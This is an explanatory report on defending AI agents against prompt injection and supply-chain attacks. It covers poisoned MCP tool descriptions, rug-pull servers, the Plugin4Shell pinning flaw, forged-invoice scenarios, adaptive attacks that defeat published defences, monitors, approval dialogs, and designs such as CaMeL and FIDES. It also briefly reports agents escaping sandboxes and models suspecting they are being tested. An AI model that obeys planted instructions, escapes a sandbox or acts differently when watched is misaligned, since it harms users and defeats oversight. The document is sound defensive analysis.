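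It therefore makes more sense for a marketplace to act on what the scanners find than on how many of them flag a skill. Blocking only the skills that all three scanners flag would stop almost nothing, while blocking every skill that any scanner flags would remove much of the catalogue. The marketplace could instead remove skills that contain known malware, for example, and have a person review those that request broad access.

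### Scanners for MCP servers

An MCP scanner may read a server's tool descriptions, its code or both. A scanner that reads only descriptions can miss most kinds of malicious server. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which concentrates on tool descriptions, on 120 malicious servers generated for the study, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner detected four of the 120.

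*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Cisco's MCP scanner, run offline with all its built-in rules. In sessions involving tampered servers, the scanner detected 15.9% of the malicious cases and had a false-alarm rate of 16.3%. Because these rates were nearly equal, a warning was no evidence of an attack. The scanner checked only the list of tools that a server advertised, so it missed reworded instructions and servers whose code had changed while the list stayed the same.

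Running a server in an isolated test environment can reveal more than reading its code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a tool that did both on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Reading the code exposed only the two written in Python, because the tool couldn't properly analyse the seven written in JavaScript. Running the servers exposed all nine. The tool also detected 367 of 491 poisoned samples from MCPTox, or 74.7%. However, nine servers is a very small test, and a server that does harm only after a particular trigger can appear safe during testing.

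Scanners have done better at finding ordinary programming flaws. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a tool that traces whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation and then tries to confirm the flaw by running the server. In its developers' test on 260 servers, the tool missed 7.7% of the vulnerable ones and raised no false alarms. Two existing scanners missed at least 56.1 percentage points more. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of unannounced changes in MCP servers, reports a manual check of its scanner that found a real problem in two of the 120 files the scanner had passed.

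These results are useful for finding careless code, but a malicious server can do harm without a programming flaw. The line that postmark-mcp used to copy emails was ordinary, working code. To identify it as theft, a scanner would need evidence that the user wanted the email to go only to the named recipients.

### What a signature covers

A signature on a component works like one on an agent card. Checking it detects changes made to the files after the publisher signed them, but not code that an attacker inserted before then. For example, a signature from AWS on the compromised Amazon Q extension would have been valid.

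Signing is still uncommon for skills. Koc and colleagues show it as the last step of ClawHub's review process, labelled "proposed, not yet implemented". Signing would let users who get a skill through a copy or a mirror confirm that it matches the original.

MCP servers have a further gap because the client gets the tool description from the running server. Suppose the publisher of the currency converter signs its package, and the company verifies the signature before installing it. Each time the converter starts, it downloads its current tool description from the publisher's website and passes it to the client. An attacker who breaks into that website can add the false instruction about a clearing account. The signed files haven't changed, so the signature remains valid, and the model reads the new instruction.

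In symbols, let P be the package, s its signature and K the publisher's public key. The company checks that

Verify(K, P, s) = true

This check covers the description d only if d is part of P. Even then, a program can contain two descriptions and show the second only after the user has approved the first, much as the server in the WhatsApp demonstration did. The signature would cover both descriptions even though the user had reviewed only the first. With a hosted server, the company usually has no package to verify.

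Protecting the description would require the publisher to sign the tool list itself or the client to pin the approved list. Neither would replace a signature on the code. Cisco's scanner missed altered servers because their descriptions had stayed the same, and a signed tool list would not have revealed the changes either.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Pinning means choosing one exact version of a component and refusing any other. For a plugin kept in a code repository, the pin is usually the fingerprint of a commit, a saved snapshot of the code. A reviewer approves that snapshot, and the agent is supposed to install the same one on every machine.

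On 17 September 2026, AIR published a flaw in how the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI installed plugins pinned to an approved version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would report that it had installed the approved version.

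Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) adds that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. A user who had installed a reviewed plugin could receive the attacker's code at the next update without doing anything. The simple remedy is for the agent to check the snapshot after fetching it and stop if it doesn't match the pinned one.

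The four vendors responded differently. The table gives the position in late September 2026, mainly from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026).

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June, but the release notes did not mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
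| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product in favour of Antigravity |

GitHub replied that its own hosting service blocks the technique, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. AIR's researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. GitHub's reply is a good reason to think many users were safe, but it doesn't cover plugins from other hosts. A marketplace can't fully protect users either, because the agent decides what to install.

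The Plugin4Shell flaw is well supported, since two vendors changed their software in response. AIR's claim that it is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem is hard to accept after Context7 and the dispute over MCP's local-launch interface. AIR also sells products of its own, and says their customers were not affected.

Many plugins may not be pinned at all. Red Hat (2026) warns developers that updates to Claude Code plugins involve no fixed version or fingerprint, and that anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is in the repository at that moment. This seems to contradict AIR's account, probably because a marketplace can pin a plugin but doesn't have to. A company therefore needs to check whether its marketplace does.

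### Fixed skills and servers that update themselves

How much a pin protects depends on how the component reaches the agent.

| Component | When it can change | What a pin covers |
|---|---|---|
| A skill copied to the company's machine | When someone updates the copy | The skill's own files, but not web pages or services it refers to |
| A local MCP server at a fixed version | When someone chooses a new version | The server's package, and its dependencies only if they are fixed too |
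| A local MCP server that fetches its latest version at each start | At any restart | Nothing, until someone specifies a version |
| A hosted MCP server | At any time | At most the tool list that the client has stored |

A plain skill is the easiest to control, because a reviewer can read the same files that the agent will read. A server that fetches its latest version is much harder to control. If the invoice parser works this way, the company may test one version on Monday and run another on Tuesday because someone restarted the machine. The advantage is that security fixes arrive as quickly as malicious releases do.

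Pinning a component to one version can delay security fixes. In October 2026 Pillar Security disclosed a flaw in the coding agent OpenCode that could let a malicious MCP server run code on a developer's machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that OpenCode's maker had fixed it on 28 September without a public advisory or an entry in the standard list of vulnerabilities. A company that installed every update would have had the fix that day, but one that had pinned the previous version and relied on security alerts would have had no reason to update until Pillar published its report three weeks later.

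A short delay is a compromise between the two. *SHA pin first-party GitHub Actions*, a change to a GitHub software project, fixes the exact version of each component in the project's build process and delays automated updates by three days. The value of the delay depends on how quickly other people spot a bad release. Three days would have been enough to avoid the two malicious PyPI packages in the Paperclip campaign, which researchers reported within about two hours, but not the altered Paperclip skills, which stayed available for 22 days.

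Waiting longer to install updates helps a company avoid more malicious releases but leaves known flaws open for longer. For the payment tool, a company might reasonably hold back ordinary updates for a week or two and let a person approve urgent security fixes at once. That works only if the vendor announces which updates are urgent. OpenCode's maker did not do so, and neither did Anthropic in the case of Plugin4Shell.

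### Inventories and monitoring for change

A software bill of materials lists the components in a system, with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials also lists models, skills, prompts and data. A company can use the list to find out within minutes whether it runs postmark-mcp, instead of searching every developer's laptop, though the list doesn't block anything. The check matters because removing a package from a registry leaves the installed copies in place.

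A useful record of an agent's component would include its source, the fingerprint of its files and the approved tool description. For a hosted server, it would also need the address and the date of the last check. Without the description, an investigator could identify a server the agent had used but not the text the model had received from it.

Software that builds an inventory from declarations will miss most dependencies, since few of the skills in Jia and colleagues' study formally declare them. Unannounced fixes are also a problem, because an inventory could show that a company runs a vulnerable version of OpenCode, but a tool that compares the inventory with published vulnerabilities would find no match.

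Hosted servers also come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers reachable over the internet and measured a turnover of 41.6% in three days. The servers a company relies on may be more stable, and the study could not cover servers running on local machines. Still, a server list updated quarterly would be a poor guide to what the company's agents can connect to.

Monitoring compares the current state of a component with the approved one. According to *MCPGuard* (2025), mcp-scan checks the client's settings and monitors MCP traffic for unauthorised changes to tools, and *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists rug pulls among the things mcp-scan looks for. Comparing the fingerprints of the current and approved tool lists would catch the new instruction in the currency converter however the attacker worded it, whereas a scanner would have to recognise the wording as hostile. However,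 the comparison also stops the agent when an honest developer corrects a spelling mistake. Someone then has to read the change, and a person who sees many harmless changes may start approving them without reading them.

The comparison also assumes that the approved version was safe. OX's study suggested that most of the malicious servers it found were harmful from the first version OX saw, and monitoring for changes would not flag those. A hosted server can also start copying invoices to an outsider while its tool list stays the same. The company could then detect the theft only from what the server does with the data, which may happen entirely on someone else's computers.

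### Rules and advice

Much official guidance on these controls is voluntary. In its Secure Software Development Framework (2022), the US standards agency NIST advises developers to keep provenance records for a release's components and to give users a way to verify the release. The framework is not legally binding by itself, but a customer can require it in a contract.

The MCP specification is a technical standard, so it binds only developers who claim to follow it. Its June 2025 version says that applications should treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The developer or the user must therefore decide which servers to trust, and the replies Shaikh and Montaruli received show how easily each party can assume that another has done so. China's May 2026 document on agents is a policy statement, so a company would have to look to the country's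 laws and regulations for legally enforceable duties.

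## Detecting tampering and asking people for approval

A company can check every component of its invoice agent and still receive the thief's email. Some defences therefore look for attacks while the chain runs, and block a step or call in a person when they detect one. The attacks each defence can catch depend on which parts of the chain it monitors.

| Defence | What it sees | When it acts | What it can miss in the invoice chain |
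|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction ranking | The labelled parts of the model's own context | As the model chooses each step | A false account number, which isn't an instruction |
| Input classifier | A piece of text, often without the user's request | Before the agent reads the text | A forged invoice in ordinary wording |
| Task comparison | The user's request and the agent's actions | Before or after a tool call | A payment the clerk did ask for, sent to the wrong account |
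| Intent profile | The agent's permitted role, plus the request or the record of the run | Before or after the run | A wrong payment that fits the role |
| Trajectory check | The series of actions and the changes they made | During or after the run | A harmful series that no rule covers |

### Ranking instructions and filtering text

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a paper from Microsoft, outlines several versions. One, Instruction Hierarchy, trains the model to prefer instructions from more privileged sources, so that the operator's standing instructions take priority over instructions in a web page. StruQ puts instructions and outside data into separate marked channels and trains the model to obey only the instruction channel. In each case, the model's preference for the right source is still a learned tendency.

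An input classifier is usually a smaller model that reads text before the agent does and blocks anything that looks like an injection. It can easily block harmless text that shares wording with attacks, such as a supplier's email saying "please ignore my previous invoice." PIGuard, one such classifier, was released with a set of harmless prompts containing these trigger words to measure this kind of error. Another tool, DataFilter, tries to remove the planted instructions and pass on the rest of the text, using the user's request to decide what to keep.

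### Comparing actions with the request

Other monitors look at what the agent does. Task Shield checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goals. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to audit the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that its goal has been hijacked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, something it read probably caused them.

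TaskTracker measures how a model's internal activity changes after the model reads outside data. Companies that rent a model over the internet usually can't use this method because they can't access that activity.

These monitors would have a good chance of catching an agent that forwards the month's correspondence, since the clerk never asked for that. They are less suited to catching the forged invoice, because the clerk did ask the agent to pay the supplier. They also treat the clerk's request as legitimate, so they can miss a dishonest one.

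### What an intent profile contains

The Microsoft researchers judge an agent's actions against its job, as set out in the three sources they trust. If these conflict, the organisation's policies come first, then the agent's role, then the developer's configuration. A lower source can fill gaps left by a higher one but can't permit what a higher one forbids.

A language model condenses these sources into an intent profile with five parts. The entries on the right are invented.

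| Part | What it records | Possible entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent's mission and expected results | Pay genuine supplier invoices that match orders |
| Function | Permitted tasks and workflows | Read invoices, match them and request payment |
| Tools | Permitted tools and the conditions on their use | Pay only accounts in the supplier register |
| Data | Permitted sources and uses of data | Keep suppliers' prices inside the company |
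| Boundary | Forbidden behaviour, and when to refuse or escalate | Ask a person when bank details change |

An agent preserves its intent if every action is consistent with the profile. Let aₜ be the action at step t, hₜ the context at that point and P the profile. C equals 1 when the action is consistent and 0 when it isn't, so the condition is

C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 1 for every step t

A hostile email breaks this condition only if the agent acts on it. The condition is also stricter than a permission check, because an agent can use a permitted tool for a purpose outside its job.

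The researchers built four protections on the profile:

- Pre-execution detection classifies a request, along with its context, before the agent acts.
- Post-execution detection classifies the full record of a run.
- Input alignment rewrites or blocks content before it reaches the agent.
- Hardening adds the profile's limits to the system prompt.

### How well intent profiles work

To test the profiles, the researchers generated a benchmark with four kinds of interaction. Benign requests fit the agent's job, while out-of-scope requests are made in good faith but fall outside it. Abusive requests are deliberate attempts to use the agent for something else, and malicious requests contain an explicit attack. A fixed procedure chose each label before a language model wrote the text. Of 1,000 candidates, 887 passed the checks, covering 35 agents, and a manual review of 100 found 98 correctly labelled.

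In pre-execution detection, the classifier's average F1 score across the four kinds was 79% with a profile, 45% with the raw policies and settings instead, and 43% with neither. Most of the gain came from out-of-scope requests, where the score rose from 8% to 76%. The profile was based on the raw documents, so the improvement seems to come from organising the information. However, the model that wrote the profiles also vetted the benchmark's samples, which may have favoured the profiles.

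A second test used 10,536 runs of AgentDojo's simulated agents, including 2,480 successful attacks. It measured AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen other run. A monitor with the profile reached 94.9%, compared with 90.9% for AlignmentCheck and 84.3% for a model that saw the run but had no information about the agent's role.

The ranking changes once the monitor's scores are turned into alerts. At a threshold of 0.5, the profile-based monitor caught 93.3% of the successful attacks, and 75.9% of its alerts were correct. AlignmentCheck caught 91.2%, with 95.9% of its alerts correct. These rates imply that the profile-based monitor caught about 50 more attacks but also raised roughly 640 more false alarms. Most of those alarms probably concerned failed attacks, which a company might still want to know about. Only 97 runs contained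 no attack, too few to show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

The third test measured refusals in simulated responses.

| Protection | Legitimate requests completed | Out-of-scope requests fully refused | Malicious requests fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 49% | 44% |
| DataFilter | 90% | 67% | 66% |
| Profile-based input alignment | 91% | 85% | 66% |
| Profile-based hardening | 94% | 77% | 64% |

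Input alignment therefore lowered performance on legitimate work by six percentage points, or about 14 of the benchmark's 237 benign requests. Against malicious requests it did no better than DataFilter, and the agent still complied at least partly with about a third of them. The profile's clearest advantage is keeping an agent to its job, which is useful but doesn't necessarily stop a skilled attacker.

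For the forged invoice, the result would again depend on whether the profile restricts payments to a protected supplier register.

### Judging the whole run

A series of permitted actions can break a rule that no single action breaks. Suppose a company allows its agent to make payments of up to £5,000 each but no more than £20,000 a day in total. If x₁ to xₙ are the day's payments, the two rules are

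xᵢ ≤ 5,000 for every i

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ 20,000

Five payments of £4,500 satisfy the first rule but break the second. A monitor that checks each payment without keeping a record of earlier ones can't enforce the second rule.

This point is central to Lotfi and colleagues' argument for judging an agent's trajectory, meaning the whole series of its actions and their effects. They describe two cases that involve no attacker. In one, an agent managing a 5G network repeatedly lowers the priority of the emergency services' share of capacity. Each change passes its own check, but together they make the service miss its required recovery time. In the other, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges, each for a good reason, and breaks a rule on total observation time.

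They find gaps in the existing tools. Many runtime guards keep no record of how the system has changed. Monitors that learn from past runs can recognise unusual behaviour, but they may miss a forbidden sequence of actions they have never seen. Some newer tools enforce rules about order and timing, but people have to write those rules by hand. Most enforcement also covers one agent at a time, so it would not connect the email the clerk's agent read with the transfer the payment agent made.

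The argument is sound, but Lotfi and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than a tested system. Microsoft's results suggest that seeing the whole run is not enough, since the monitor with no information about the agent's role did worst. The STAC experiments also suggest this, because GPT-4.1 usually made the harmful final call even though it had access to the whole conversation.

A monitor that reads the log only after a run has finished can help to recover a payment but can't prevent it. To prevent it, the system has to check the run so far before each action that would be hard to reverse. In the invoice chain, that check could hold any payment to an account that the agent had recently added to the supplier's record.

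### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Most of the success rates above come from fixed sets of attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and revise the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

The researchers used automated methods that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. Adaptive attacks beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time. The table covers most of the other defences.

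| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
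| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompting defences, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate against their defence. The remaining two defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, failed in every case tested. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human contestants collectively broke every scenario.

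Unlike a thief with an email account, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, against the classifiers, could see the confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues defend this by saying that security research normally assumes an attacker who knows the system. That is the right assumption for deciding whether a defence is sound, but the rates don't predict how often a stranger's first email will work. They also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed from one defence to another.

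Nasr and colleagues still see some value in classifiers, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks, but adaptive attacks got past even several classifiers combined. Companies also combine different kinds of defences. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses hardened system prompts, spotlighting and a detection service called Prompt Shields. The result for spotlighting alone can't be applied directly to that combination.

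Intent profiles have not yet been shown to pass a test of this kind. Their AgentDojo results came from 11 fixed attack techniques against GPT-4o, an old model. An attacker who knew what the profile permitted would try to make the theft look like permitted work.

### What developers report about their newest models

Some developers now test with attackers who adapt or try repeatedly, and publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Most of the public figures come from Anthropic's cards. The company has tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts in each environment. By contrast, the technology news site VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on the model's connections to outside services.

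The table draws on VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, The Decoder's report on Opus 4.5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Claude model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
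| | | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Rate per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not comparable with the rows above | 0% |
| | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |

The screen and browser figures for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 are with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. Anthropic's browser safeguards made a very large difference for Opus 4.8, so a company that uses the model without them shouldn't expect a rate of 0.5%.

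Repeated attempts help the attacker, though less than simple probability would suggest. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 0.99

The observed figure was 63%. Some scenarios probably resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly, so a company can learn little from the average about its own invoice agent, which might be one of the weak cases.

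Opus 5's score of zero is good evidence of progress in browsers, but it does not show that the problem is gone. Opus 4.8 also scored zero across 129 environments with safeguards on and extended thinking off. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real use, the true failure rate could still be 2% or 3%.

Opus 5 has done much worse in another setting. In September 2026 Willison described researcher Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode, which replaces many approval requests with automatic checks. Rehberger claims the attack works 80% of the time. This is one researcher's figure for one attack, but Anthropic had recently made auto mode the default.

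Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released that same month, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. It also warns that the newer model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Another problem arose in November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

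### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

As with skill scanners, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents make 20,000 tool calls a day and that two of them carry out an attack. The detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. On an average day it raises

0.90 × 2 = 1.8 correct alerts

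0.01 × 19,998 ≈ 200 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Checking the alerts at a minute each takes more than three hours a day, and the reviewer learns that almost all of them are harmless. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half of the alerts to be real.

Checking fewer actions helps much more than slightly improving the detector. Suppose both attacks end in a payment and the agents make only 300 payments a day. If the company runs the same detector on payments alone, it gets about three false alerts and 1.8 correct ones a day, so more than a third of the alerts are real. However, the company no longer looks for attacks that read or leak data without making a payment.

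### What the person approves

When software asks a person to approve an action, the approval is meaningful only if the software runs the action it showed. This property is called consent integrity. It requires the dialog to reveal every difference that matters and the software to run exactly the call it displayed.

The first part has a simple form. Let D(c) be what the person sees for a call c. For any two calls c and c′ that differ in their effects,

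D(c) ≠ D(c′)

Cursor's dialog for the addition tool failed this test because a call that contained the user's private key looked the same as one that did not. The WhatsApp dialog came closer to passing, since the user could find the stolen messages by scrolling sideways, but people will often miss a difference they have to look for.

An approval may not protect the user if the tool or its arguments change before the call runs. A tool might fetch new code, or an agent might reuse an earlier approval for a call with a different account number. The software can prevent this reuse by tying each approval to the exact tool, version and arguments, and asking again if any of them changes. It still can't show the user what a hosted server will do with the data after the call.

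The agent's own description of an action is a poor basis for approving it, because an attacker may have influenced that description, as in the concealed attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected. The approval dialog should therefore take its contents directly from the call.

Even an accurate dialog can leave the clerk without the information needed to judge a payment. "Pay £4,200 to this supplier", with the full account number, correctly describes the fraudulent payment, but few clerks know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. A more useful dialog would add that the account is new, that the agent entered it today, and that the number came from an email. The clerk could then phone the supplier on a number already on file.

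### How often to ask

Lotfi and colleagues note that an agent may make thousands of tool calls while a person reviews only a handful of decisions. Asking for approval of every call would not fix this if people stopped reading the requests. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic accepts that constant requests can cause fatigue and make people pay less attention to what they authorise. This is a developer's observation rather than a measurement, so it doesn't show how many requests it takes for attention to fail.

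People can miss attacks even when reading is their only task, as the fifteen reviewers of the poisoned README files did. The group was small, and they were examining documents rather than approving a stream of actions. Still, a clerk asked to approve an agent's actions while working through a queue of invoices would probably do no better.

Anthropic's approach for coding agents is to confine them to certain files and network addresses and let them work there without asking for approval each time. The invoice agent could likewise search orders and read attachments freely, and ask only before it changes a supplier's bank details or pays a new account. Those requests would be rare enough that the clerk could make the telephone call each time.

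## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Even if the clerk makes every telephone call, a hostile email may mislead the invoice agent without triggering a request for approval. Some defences therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, and limit what a misled agent can do. The simplest defences restrict the agent's permissions and connections to other systems. More ambitious designs, such as CaMeL and FIDES, change how the agent works so that untrusted text has less influence over its actions.

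### Permissions, credentials and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read one mailbox, search orders and request payments, but it doesn't need to edit supplier records. Without that permission, it could not have copied the thief's account number into those records, where the number looked genuine a month later.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system built on this principle. Before an agent starts, it must declare the files, network addresses and tools its task requires, and the system provides only those. An agent that hasn't declared network access has no function for opening a connection, so it can't contact an outside server even if it tries to follow a malicious instruction in an email.

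Short-lived credentials, such as a payment token that expires after ten minutes, limit how long a thief can use them. They don't stop a misled agent from making a payment itself while the token is valid.

A company can also keep credentials away from the agent. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security vendor Sophos, describes a simple version in which the agent writes a request and a separate program adds the password before sending it, so the agent never sees a password it could reveal. But if the agent can choose the address, it can still direct the request, password included, to an attacker's server. In a stricter version, the agent only names an operation and supplies its parameters, and the separate program builds the whole request and sends it to a fixed address. McKerchar found no single project that offered everything this requires. Even with the stricter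 version, a misled agent could still fill in the wrong account number.

A sandbox confines a running agent to certain files, programs and network addresses. Claude Code and OpenClaw both have one, but McKerchar notes that users have to switch it on. OpenClaw's documentation describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", and McKerchar says agents have escaped from sandboxes in several cases, sometimes because they could not complete a task inside.

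Even a perfect sandbox has to allow the actions the job requires. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read internal data, summarise it and write a report. In sequence, these permitted actions can leak confidential information outside the company.

Limits on outgoing connections have a similar weakness. They would stop a rigged invoice parser from copying files to an unknown server, but they probably would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the hidden copies left through the same email service as the genuine messages. The list of approved addresses also needs upkeep. In ForcedLeak, researchers bought an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's list.

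### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

A company that reviews each permission separately can miss a dangerous combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out

If an agent can read untrusted content, access private data and send information out, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content to have the agent send them the data. Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid this combination entirely. This can be hard because a single tool may supply all three capabilities. The MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, could read public comments from strangers, open private repositories and publish changes.

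The trifecta covers only data theft, so an agent could avoid it and still pay the thief who sent the forged invoice. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more cases by allowing an agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrusted input (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and the ability to change something or communicate externally (C). An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check.

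Removing any one property also removes useful work.

| Property removed or restricted | Meta's example | What the user gives up | Effect on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted input | An internal coding agent that reads only material from approved authors | Help with material from strangers or the open web | It can't read invoices from new suppliers |
| B: sensitive access | A research agent whose browser has none of the user's logins | Tasks that depend on the user's accounts or files | It can't use the order database or the bank |
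| C: acting or communicating | A travel assistant that asks before every booking | Bookings without supervision | It prepares payments, and a person approves each one |

The invoice agent needs all three properties, so the last row is the only practical choice. The company then depends on the clerk to notice a wrong account number. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if someone confirms a warning without reading it.

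A company could also appear to satisfy the rule by splitting the work between two agents. The first reads emails and orders (A and B), and the payment agent uses the bank to move money (B and C). But the handover message contains values from the email, so the payment agent also processes untrusted input (A). Memory causes the same problem, because a note an agent saved from last month's email brings untrusted input into today's session. The rule protects the company only if it applies to the whole chain, including whatever the agents store.

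Meta allows an agent to change properties during a session. For example, an agent might research suppliers on the open web, then permanently switch off outside communication before it opens the company's files. This permits some tasks that a fixed pair of properties would exclude.

Other researchers openly accept that securing agents limits what they can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The question is then how much useful work agents can still do under a secure design.

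### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, lets an agent have all three of Meta's properties but restricts how untrusted content can affect its actions. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a planning model never receives untrusted content, and a separate model with no tools processes it. Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL connects the two models through a program in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

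Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the latest invoice if it matches an order. The planning model turns this request into code before any model reads the email. A simplified version might be:

```
email = get_invoice_email()
invoice = ask_reading_model("Extract order number, amount, account", email)
order = find_order(invoice.order_number)
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    request_payment(order.supplier, invoice.account, invoice.amount)
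```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the code:

1. It fetches the email and tags it as content from an outside sender.
2. It gives the email to the reading model, which must return an order number, an amount and an account number. If the email contains an instruction to forward the month's correspondence, the reading model may fall for it, but all it can do is fill in those three values.
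3. It tags the three values as coming from the email.
4. It finds the order and compares the amounts.
5. Before it requests the payment, it runs a policy, a small function that examines the call, the arguments and their tags and decides whether to allow it. The company can also have the interpreter ask the clerk when an argument comes from an unfamiliar source.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, the tags record where each value came from and who may read it.

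The email can't add a step, because the planning model finished the program without seeing the email. The thief can still influence whether an existing step runs, by quoting an amount that makes the comparison succeed, and also supplies the account number. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case where an injected instruction can't change an outgoing email's subject or body. The recipient's address still comes from untrusted text, and its tag records this.

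The tag protects the company only if a policy uses it. With a policy that checks only the amount, the interpreter would send the money to the thief. A better policy would check the account against the protected supplier register. If s is the supplier, a is the account in the call and R(s) is the account in the register, the rule is

allow the payment only if a = R(s)

The forged invoice fails this test. An invoice from a genuine supplier that has just changed banks also fails, until someone confirms the change and updates the register. A forger could still trigger a payment to a genuine supplier by quoting that supplier's order number, but the money would not reach the forger.

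*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses mathematically what the tags add to the Dual LLM pattern. In one example, an agent with access to private notes answers an email. Without tags, an injection can't add a call, but it can make the reading model copy the notes into the reply the agent was already going to send. With tags, the reply counts as private and the interpreter blocks it. An attacker who can see the contents of blocked requests may still learn something about the notes. Showing only the name of the blocked tool prevents this leak.

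*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that in tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was substantially more secure than spotlighting, repeating the user's request or filtering the available tools, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Willison considers it the first credible defence against injection that doesn't just add more AI. CaMeL's developers write that the problem is not fully solved, mainly because users have to write and maintain the policies.

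### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, and enforces rules on which actions the data may influence and where it may go. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time instead of writing a whole program first.

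In FIDES, an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. A result that draws on several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels. If the clerk and supplier Alder may read one price list, and the clerk and supplier Birch may read another, then the permitted readers of a summary of both are

{clerk, Alder} ∩ {clerk, Birch} = {clerk}

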